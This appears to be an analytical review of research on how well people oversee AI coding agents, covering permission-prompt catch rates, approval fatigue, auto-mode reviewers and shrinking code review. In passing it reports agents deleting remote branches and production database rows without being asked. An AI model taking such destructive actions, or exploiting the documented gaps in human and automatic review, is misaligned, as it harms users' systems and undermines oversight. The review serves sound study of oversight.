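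None of these experiments shows that people miss more faults in an agent's code than in a colleague's. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that reviewed human-written functions, and reviewers miss many bugs in ordinary code review too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers had approved. That figure comes from real changes and isn't comparable with a miss rate for planted faults, but it suggests that agent authorship doesn't fully explain the 61% miss rate among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants.

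### From one function to a large diff

Participants in these experiments had far less to read than someone reviewing a 600-line diff. Dissanayake and colleagues used single functions, Kaufman and Murali single assertions, and Khojah and colleagues independent files of about 77 lines. None of these experiments varied the size of a change while keeping the planted faults the same. Singh and colleagues come closest by varying complexity, but a 600-line change can be simple if it repeats the same edit in 14 files. Reviewers of a large change also have to find the few lines that matter and remember what an earlier file did.

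Faults were also unusually common in these experiments. Two-thirds of the functions that the agent wrote in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were faulty, as were half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study. A capable agent making routine changes should produce far fewer faults, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share in practice than these experiments suggest.

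Other differences between the experiments and real work may make developers better at finding defects in practice. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, whereas a developer who handles real customers' money might routinely test refunds. Developers also know their own projects, can ask colleagues for help and may have better tests. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled agent does not represent today's more capable ones, and a current agent might find the ignored refunds itself if someone asked it to check. Inexperience alone does not explain the poor detection, because although Tang and Huang relied on students, most of Kaufman and Murali's participants and many of Khojah and colleagues' were professional developers.

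Large diffs are hard to study because few volunteers want to read them. *First Come First Served* (2022), an online experiment on code review, used a fairly small code change, partly because a larger one would have made more participants drop out. A similar experiment with 600-line diffs would also risk a biased sample, since the people who finished would probably be more patient than most reviewers.

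## Experiments on how scrutiny changes over a session

Permission prompts suit long experiments better than large diffs do, because a person can answer one in seconds and a session can contain dozens. This let Anthropic, in its test with planted commands, compare testers near the start of a session with testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, in the article that announced auto mode as the default.

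A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. Each tester encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through the session. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation focused on how they answered prompts.

Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%, so chance in the selection of testers can't explain such a low catch rate. Auto mode's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the reviewer had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped the other 110.

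| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Some dangerous commands were evidently harder to recognise than others. Testers stopped 15% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, rather than 6. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the published figures but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode.

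Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. This omission matters more for judging auto mode than for judging the testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands and so were clearly not refusing everything.

### Early and late prompts

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts stopped about 5%. The automatic reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

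The large fall from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. It would account for a larger share among developers who spend most of their day beyond the fiftieth prompt, but even beyond that point, 83 of every 95 misses would still have happened at the early rate. Even if breaks fully returned these testers to their early rate, the testers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands.

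Late in the session, testers stopped 5% of clearly dangerous commands, only slightly more than the share of permission prompts that people refuse in ordinary use of Claude Code. That share is about 3%, and most of those prompts are presumably harmless. The comparison is rough because the people and the work were different.

Anthropic does not report how many testers the 5% catch rate covers, so its precision is uncertain. If the catch rate was highest early and lowest late, no more than about 300 testers can have been shown their dangerous command after 50 prompts, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. The 95% interval around 5% would be about 3% to 8% with 300 testers, but about 1% to 17% with only 40, which would make the evidence for a decline much weaker.

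### Different people at different points

Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and the experiment never measured the same person's attention twice.

This means the published decline could appear even if no individual tester became less careful. People who click without reading get through more prompts in an hour than people who read. If the vendor scheduled the dangerous command by elapsed time, the fast clickers would more often have already answered 50 prompts when it appeared. Suppose that careful testers stop 20% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, and fast clickers stop 2%. A group with five careful testers for every fast clicker would stop 17%, and a group with the reverse ratio would stop 5%, which matches the published figures.

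Sorting of this kind probably explains only part of the gap, because the example needs a drastic change in who is answering. Sorting could also work in the opposite direction. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to people's files, examined 290 reports and classed 80 as cases of automatic approval. It describes users who switch off every prompt because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. If Anthropic's testers could do something similar, the most impatient ones would have left the comparison before the fiftieth prompt. The remaining testers would have been more patient than average, and the true decline would be steeper than the published one.

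The commands might also have differed, since a long session may involve a different task in which dangerous commands are harder to recognise. The automatic reviewer serves as a control for this. Its block rate did not fall with session length, which suggests that dangerous commands late in a session were no harder to spot, at least for software.

A within-person design would show whether sorting explains the gap. The vendor could plant two comparable commands in each session, say at the 5th and 60th prompts, and swap which came first for half the testers. If individuals become less careful, about 17 of 100 testers would stop the early command and about 5 would stop the late one. If sorting produced the whole gap, about as many would stop the late command as the early one. Each tester would count towards both figures, so differences between testers in habits, speed or expertise could not produce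 a gap.

The same data would show whether the decline comes from a few people or the whole group. Overall scrutiny would fall by the same amount if twelve careful people stopped reading altogether or if everyone read slightly less, but a team would handle the two cases differently. It could rotate people who stop reading off prompts after half an hour, while a group that reads slightly less would need fewer prompts overall.

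When a session contains more than one planted dangerous command, someone who catches the first will probably look harder at everything after it. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began to suspect a trap. Researchers can instead plant one command per person and assign its position at random before the session starts. This removes the sorting as long as nearly everyone reaches the later position, but it can't show which individuals changed.

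### Testers in someone else's project

The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so a command that deletes a folder was less alarming, and approving it may even have been reasonable. But people who know that someone is evaluating them tend to take more care. Developers working on their own projects could therefore do better or worse than 13.6%, though higher stakes seem likely to help them.

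The dangerous command may also have been easier for an attentive reader to catch because it was out of place. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the command presumably had little to do with what the agent had just been doing. Harmful commands should be harder to catch when they grow out of the task, as they did in the incidents from Anthropic's own log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches.

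These features affect the overall rate more than the decline, but they could also affect the decline, because paid testers may hurry as they near the end of a job whose result they will never use. It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

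Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining to customers why its software would stop asking them for approval. It had also committed itself to the conclusion in March 2026, five months before publishing the experiment, when it wrote that constant requests lead over time to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. None of this makes the counts wrong, and an outside vendor recorded them. But Anthropic reported the decline, the part of the experiment most open to other explanations, only as two rounded percentages. Outsiders could test the decline if Anthropic published the number of testers and catches at each stage of the session.

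### Tired, used to the prompts, or reassured

If individual testers did become less careful, it is hard to tell why from the published figures. Time spent, the number of prompts and the number of harmless commands all increased together, so the vigilance decrement, habituation and complacency could each have contributed.

The size of the fall is some evidence that the vigilance decrement isn't the whole explanation. Mackworth's observers lost about 10% of their accuracy in the first half hour, whereas the testers' catch rate fell by about 70% of its starting value. Timing might also help test the explanation, since most of the vigilance decrement occurs within 20 to 35 minutes. At one prompt a minute, testers would reach the fiftieth prompt well after that, but with an agent working in bursts they could reach it in a quarter of an hour. Anthropic reports the number of prompts but not how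 many minutes they took.

Habituation fits the way Anthropic divided the sessions and how some developers describe their own behaviour. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The study suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. That would favour habituation over complacency, although people may not know why they stopped reading.

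If complacency lowers scrutiny, scrutiny should recover when the agent visibly fails. Anthropic's experiment couldn't test this because it included no such failure. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did somewhat better immediately after a visible failure, but the comparison included very few people.

There is also an explanation that involves no lapse of attention. Testers may simply have learned that the commands were safe. Suppose a tester starts out expecting one harmful prompt in 20, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier prompts. After 50 harmless ones, the standard way of updating such a belief gives

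expected share of harmful prompts = 1 / (20 + 50) ≈ 1.4%

If a needless refusal and a miss are equally bad, the evidence the tester needs before refusing a command rises from 19 to 1 at the start to 69 to 1 after 50 harmless prompts. A clearly dangerous command should still provide enough evidence once someone has read it. What the tester learns from the harmless prompts matters because it makes reading seem less worthwhile. At five seconds per prompt, the reading time per expected harmful command rises from 100 seconds at the start to 350 seconds after those 50 prompts.

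None of these accounts explains why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on. The rarity of such commands could, since the low-prevalence effect does not need a long session to develop. Some testers may not have understood the commands. Those who had used coding agents for months may have been habituated before the session began, since Vance and colleagues found that people recover only partially from habituation overnight.

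Scrutiny does not always fall as a session continues. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects in their second round than in their first, after learning which of their earlier solutions were wrong. Anthropic's testers presumably got no such feedback, because approving a dangerous command had no visible effect.

### The strain of checking code

Two experiments measured the effort of working with AI-written text or code, rather than the faults people miss. They are relevant to one part of the argument about fatigue, the claim that checking wears people out.

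CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews a paper of the same name by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Sixty people worked on three Python tasks in a single session, with a small check the next day. The researchers compared working without AI to working with three kinds of assistant: one that made suggestions inside the code, one with a chat window, and one with a structured form for requests. All three used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface.

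Participants with AI reported less workload, finished sooner and wrote more correct programs. Yet stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and Fan and colleagues attribute part of the rise to what they call verification load. They built an index of it from traces of people's behaviour: failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches of attention. The index partly "mediated" the rise in fatigue, which means that the total can be divided in two:

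total rise in fatigue = (rise in verification load × fatigue per unit of load) + remaining rise

As a hypothetical example, suppose fatigue rises by 10 points over the session, verification load rises by 2 units, and each extra unit of load is associated with 3 more points of fatigue. The rise in verification load then accounts for 6 of the 10 points, but not the other 4.

This division doesn't establish that checking caused the fatigue. Tired programmers also pause more, write code that fails and take longer to get it running, so fatigue itself would raise the index. Fan and colleagues varied the interface at random but could not assign people directly to a high or low verification load. A clearer test would have some participants check every suggestion and give others the same suggestions already checked.

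In the experiment, AI help reduced the workload of a task, but fatigue still built up across tasks. A developer could therefore find reviewing each agent-written change easier than writing the code and still be worn out by the tenth. The outcomes in the review (workload, time, correctness, stress and fatigue) don't show whether that developer would then miss more faults.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked whether people notice how hard they are working. Twenty computer science students read six short pieces of Java code and answered four questions about each. For three of the pieces, they could use Google's Gemini in a chat window while reading, but not while answering the questions. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button worn on the thumb. People take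 longer to press the button when the main task demands more attention.

Students took 11.2% longer to react to the vibrations when they used AI, and they missed more of them (7%, compared with 3% without AI). The slowdown was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the questions that followed, when they no longer had the chat window. But they did not rate the tasks as significantly more demanding with AI, and their scores on the questions were almost identical (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without).

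White and colleagues conclude that students did not notice the extra effort. That is plausible, but the questionnaires were much less sensitive than the reaction times. The reaction times came from 8,048 button presses, whereas 20 students rating six tasks give at most 120 answers per questionnaire, so a small rise in felt effort could easily have gone undetected. White and colleagues also acknowledge that slower presses may reflect deeper engagement rather than strain.

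White and colleagues suspect that the slowdown lingered because students who had used AI understood the code less well and had to work harder without it. About a quarter of them said they had let the AI's explanations replace reading the code, which supports that view. Fatigue could also have caused the slowdown, but the experiment gives no particular reason to think so. Each piece of code was only 30 to 70 lines long, nobody read one for more than six minutes, and students rested for a minute between tasks. The researchers also varied the order to keep tiredness from distorting the results. The experiment therefore compares the strain of two ways of reading code rather than the start and end of a session.

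If White and colleagues are right, developers can't rely on feeling tired to tell them when to stop reviewing. But some do feel the strain. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had not eased the mental load, because they were accountable for the result and had to go through it line by line. The students, by contrast, were answering quiz questions about code that nobody owned.

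### Decline within a long diff

The strongest data on how scrutiny changes over a session come from Anthropic's experiment, but they concern permission prompts, and applying the figures to diffs would be a mistake. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different approval requests display. It finds that the prompts that dominate current products show the least information, often a single raw command, while diffs and plans show the most. A person given a prompt decides whether to read one line, whereas a person given a diff may read the first files closely and the last ones hardly at all, then approve them all at once.

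To detect that kind of decline, researchers have to vary where in the change a fault appears. The online experiment *First Come First Served* did this on a small scale by planting two faults in different files and switching the files' positions for some reviewers. Reviewers were less likely to find one of the faults when its file came last, but position made no clear difference for the other. This is direct evidence that order can matter in code review, but reviewers of a fairly small change may neglect the last file because they have already found something or assume that the important files come first. The experiment doesn't show how well reviewers sustain attention over 600 lines.

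Self-reports suggest fatigue but don't measure it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers agreed that AI-written changes had affected their fatigue, and 53% that these changes had affected their patience for review. Many developers may never read the code carefully to begin with, which would leave little room for their scrutiny to decline. In *MemoSync* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, 10 of whom rarely read the agent's code line by line and inspected it only when the results were wrong.

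An overall catch rate for large diffs could not show whether a reviewer's attention fades or is low throughout. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of the faults at the top of a 600-line diff, with the catch rate halving every 300 lines to reach 15% at the end. If faults are equally likely anywhere, this reviewer catches about 32% of them, the same total as a second reviewer who skims evenly and catches 32% everywhere. Splitting the diff into two halves, with a rest long enough to restore full attention, would raise the first reviewer's catch rate to about 43% but would not change the second's.

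## Records of what users approve and how large changes are reviewed

Developers make far more decisions in ordinary work than researchers could stage in an experiment, and software logs many of them. These logs show how many decisions reach a person, but not the share of errors that people catch.

### Prompts that users approve and prompts they never see

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that anyone would refuse. The two figures may also cover different users or prompts, since Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either one.

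Many commands run without a prompt because users have given standing permission for them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python rule is hardly narrower than a blanket one, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule lets the agent do almost anything; otherwise, about a quarter of all users have such a broad rule.

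The approval rate barely reflects the largest change in how people supervise the agent, which is that many turn off permission prompts. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips these prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode. If those sessions contain as many actions on average as the others, counting every unprompted action in them as approved would raise the approval rate only from 97% to about 98% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.97), even though users had no chance to refuse a quarter of the actions.

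The remaining prompts are probably also less routine, because people tend to turn off prompts for the commands they see most often. A 97% approval rate for the remaining prompts is therefore somewhat more worrying than the same rate for all commands would be.

Anthropic's records show that serious mistakes get past manual approval in real work. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. A standing rule, rather than a click, may have allowed some of the harmful actions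 in the manual approval sessions.

The comparison with auto mode is weaker because both figures are shares of flagged sessions. If the monitoring flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode (0.72 sessions per 1,000, against 0.63). Users also choose their mode, possibly according to the task.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

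Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Anthropic thinks this is a sign that people check plans more carefully. That is plausible, because a plan usually arrives just after the developer has described the task, while a permission prompt often interrupts other work.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to any single decision 3% of the time, as with commands. The chance of objecting to at least one of n independent decisions is then

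chance of rejecting the plan = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 decisions, this comes to 39%. The plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju ran from 12 to 18 lines, so 16 is a plausible number. Real objections are not independent, and many lines of a plan contain nothing to decide. Still, the whole difference could arise even if people read each line of a plan no more critically than they read a command.

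Some rejections are probably requests for changes. A developer who wants the password-reset email worded differently can send the agent back to planning, and Anthropic's count may well treat that as a rejection. With 39 rejections and 61 approvals per 100 plans, every task could still have ended with an approved plan, after an average of about 0.6 revisions. People can also redirect the agent by refusing a command, but a command gives them less to revise. Those who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average, or have harder tasks.

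The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they find the flaws, since participants in the earlier experiment trusted sound and flawed plans about equally. Anthropic could learn more by having independent experts rate a sample of rejected and approved plans without knowing which were which. If the rejected plans were no worse than the approved ones, users' rejections would mostly reflect their preferences.

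### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience, according to The Decoder's *ai agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during its turns, which are the stretches of work it does in response to each message. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupt around 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of the study.

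Press accounts differ on how much this matters. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) emphasises that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual, while The Decoder wrote in a heading that they "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still leave the agent alone in about 91% of turns.

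Anthropic describes the pattern as a change of strategy, in which new users tend to approve each action in advance and experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. This account is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention as they gain experience. But interruptions could rise without any rise in objections overall, because new users can refuse an action at the approval prompt, while users who have switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting.

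Longer turns would also raise the share of turns that users interrupt. If a new user's turns contained 5 actions each and an experienced user's contained 15, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean 1 interruption per 100 actions for the new user and 0.6 for the experienced one. People also interrupt to add information, not just to catch faults. Users with hundreds of sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

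Supervising by interruption works only if someone is watching. A developer who has gone back to other work will not see a command that changes the live database until it has run. In the complacency experiments, people missed the most failures when they had other work to do.

### Larger changes, and more of them

A developer can skip every approval prompt and still review the finished code, but there is now much more of it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1).

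The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell over the same period, although Adams and colleagues don't give the figures. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. The same trend appears outside Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by the developer-productivity company DX in which the median pull request grew by 64%. Both companies have products or systems to promote as answers to the problem, but a large rise in volume is easy to measure reliably.

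### Who reviews an agent's pull request

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at changes that a person and an AI tool had produced together, and most of those also closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone. Newcomers may get faster approval because they use AI for easier tasks, but a newcomer who relies on an agent is also the author least likely to notice that the codebase has, for example, a second login system.

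Duma and colleagues found that when people do take part, they are often steering the agent rather than evaluating its code. An instruction to rerun the tests and a note about a missing expiry check each count as one comment, so the researchers warn against using review metrics to measure human oversight. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) adds that reviewers frequently raise documentation and code style as well as testing and security, so even comments that evaluate the code may have little to do with faults.

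This ambiguity affects the studies that seem to show that people take more care with agents' code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans, and infers that reviewers engage with them more actively. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed human-written code.

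Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) involved a person reviewing an agent's code, so the headline total overstates the evidence. The increase is also small in absolute terms, from an average of 1.76 comments to about 1.97. Some of the added comments came from the agents. In one example, an agent offered to move part of a change into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. The dataset contains only changes that somebody commented on, so it doesn't show how many passed without comment.

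Zhong and colleagues found that 17.5% of conversations about agents' code led straight to a related code change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. But about two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued after the reviewer's first contribution, usually because the agent replied, while almost none of those about human-written code continued in the same way. The published figures imply that, among conversations that ended there, about half in each group led to a change, so reviewers of agents' code weren't clearly less effective.

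Reviewers tried to understand the code or the reasons for it in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agents' code. The difference could come from simpler tasks or clearer descriptions. Reviewers may also see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, in which case they may be approving code they understand less well.

Zhong and colleagues also found little sign that developers accept whatever an automatic reviewer proposes. Developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggested edits, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, and 85–87% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment. However, developers who ignore most of an automatic reviewer's comments could miss an important one.

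### Fewer comments for each thousand lines

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied code review in 2,135 repositories from prominent AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review. They identified AI use from traces such as a note that a tool adds to the code's history, so changes without a trace may still contain AI-written code. By the end of the study period, the share of pull requests with such traces had reached 17%.

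The table leaves out accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter. The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Inline comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
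| Inline comments per reviewed change | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the changes grew by two-thirds or more. Bodkin and colleagues take the resulting fall in comments per thousand lines as a sign of reduced attention, but much of it comes from the size of the changes. Whether the fall is a problem depends on what the added lines are. The count includes generated files, and code that a tool generated from a template needs far fewer comments than the same number of lines of new login code.

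Comments also became sparser by a similar amount on changes with no detected AI use. If people had reviewed less because they trusted AI-written code, comments on these other changes should have fallen less. A general shortage of reviewing time fits the pattern better, unless AI also wrote much of that code without being detected.

The gap in review rates between AI and other changes also depends on how repositories are weighted. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted them by number of regular contributors instead of number of changes, the rates in June 2026 were nearly equal, at 78.1% and 78.2%. A few busy projects with light review and many AI-written changes may therefore have produced the gap.

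Review was much rarer for the accounts with very large output, which typically rely on automation. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026, while the accounts grew from 5% to 15% of all merged changes. Among repositories that were active throughout, the reviewed share in June 2026 was 44%, so much of the fall reflects changes in which projects the data covered. Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote the code.

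### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, and the company came to label about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

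Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the workforce also expanded, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The researchers separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, which had none. The table applies their rounded percentages to the growth in volume.

| | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for every 100 before | Growth |
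|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People at the company wrote more reviews with comments in total than before. The median reviewer still wrote about three a month, but their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra changes got either an approval without comment or no review. A silent approval can follow a thorough reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many changes as thoroughly as before and found nothing to say about any of the additional ones.

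Some of the fall came from company policy rather than neglect. Automated review grew from 19% to 84% of pull requests, and late in the period the company began letting automated tools approve some changes. As in the open-source projects, AI authorship did not seem to have reduced scrutiny. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

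### What reverts can and cannot reveal

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company. One might expect that share to have risen if the thinner review had let many more faults through. The merge rate stayed fairly steady, drifting from 91% to 85%, but it is weak evidence of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

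A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it:

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × chance that someone notices and traces the fault × chance that they undo the change

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, people trace half of the faults, and they revert the change in 80% of those cases. The revert rate is then 2%. It is still 2% if the share of faulty changes doubles to 10%, people trace only 40% of the faults, and they revert the change in half of those cases because an agent can write a repair in minutes.

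The company's records contain a hint of this. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times in the same analysis. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that after a developer merged an AI-authored change, that developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. That test would miss faults that a colleague repaired or that nobody found within the two weeks.

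The measure also limits the comparison between AI-labelled changes and others, because it records whether a pull request is itself a revert, not whether someone later reverted it. AI-labelled pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was set, but this describes what people used AI for and doesn't show that AI-written changes were less likely to be reverted later.

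Reverts are least likely to reveal silent defects. Nobody reverts the password-reset change until an attacker uses an old link or a developer happens to reread the code. A steady revert rate is still reassuring about conspicuous failures, and He, Agarwal and colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since they can't rule out hidden costs. A steady rate is also consistent with human review having caught few faults in the first place, or with automated review and tests now catching the faults that human review used to catch.

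Meta's automated review system had handled more than 535,000 changes by the time Adams and colleagues reported on it. Developers reverted those changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. But the system accepts only changes that appear to carry little risk, so they would probably have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers sometimes fix a fault without recording an incident, and revert some changes as a precaution.

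### The time it would take to read everything

A traditional yardstick for how much reading a full human review would require comes from a 2006 study of code review at Cisco. Software teams usually cite it for the advice to read no more than about 300 to 500 lines an hour, in sessions of at most 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear, which published the study, sold the review software the Cisco developers used, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The study relied on the faults that reviewers reported, so it could not count those that everyone missed. It also predates coding agents by well over a decade, but people have presumably not become much faster at understanding code.

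In April 2026, an average developer at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied opened 44.3 pull requests over about 15 active days, or 2.9 a day. The time to read them is

hours per day = pull requests per day × lines in each ÷ lines read per hour

The median pull request had 61 lines. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing 2.9 pull requests of that size would take about 27 minutes. Houck cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day, so these reviews would just about fit.

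But a median doesn't reflect the few very large changes that contain much of the code. In Bodkin and colleagues' open-source data, the average reviewed change with detected AI use had 772 lines. If the company's pull requests were that long on average, a day's output would take 5.6 hours to read, in at least four sessions. Even someone who read 1,000 lines an hour would need more than two hours. The company's real figure is probably between 27 minutes and 5.6 hours, because the open-source average includes generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

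These hours are for one reader. If the developer who directed the agent reads the code and a colleague then reviews it, each day's output takes about one to eleven hours of their combined time.

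## What developers say about their own checking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. While 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it, so at least 42 people gave both answers. They may read the important files closely and skim the rest, so developers who report careful review may not have read every line.

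### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review, ranging from internet access to destructive commands. Overall, 64% did so often or very often for at least one type, including 61% of the careful code reviewers (64 of 105) and 67% of everyone else (65 of 97). The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, but the groups are small, and a rough 95% interval runs from 19 percentage points lower for the careful reviewers to 7 points higher. Many people who review code carefully therefore still approve some agent actions without close review, though the two habits could still be moderately related.

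"At least one type" is a low bar. Someone who often waves through web searches counts the same as someone who often waves through deletions. The shares for single types ran from 21%, for reading secrets such as passwords, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. The habit also seems to cluster in certain people. If everyone had a separate 21% chance of the habit for each of the seven types, the share with at least one would be

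1 − 0.79⁷ ≈ 81%

The real share was lower, even though most types were above 21%. Some people must therefore approve several types unread, while about a third don't often approve any type unread.

Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it can be sensible, and the researchers treat the answers as habits rather than mistakes. But the most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so few would probably discover a bad approval afterwards. People who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

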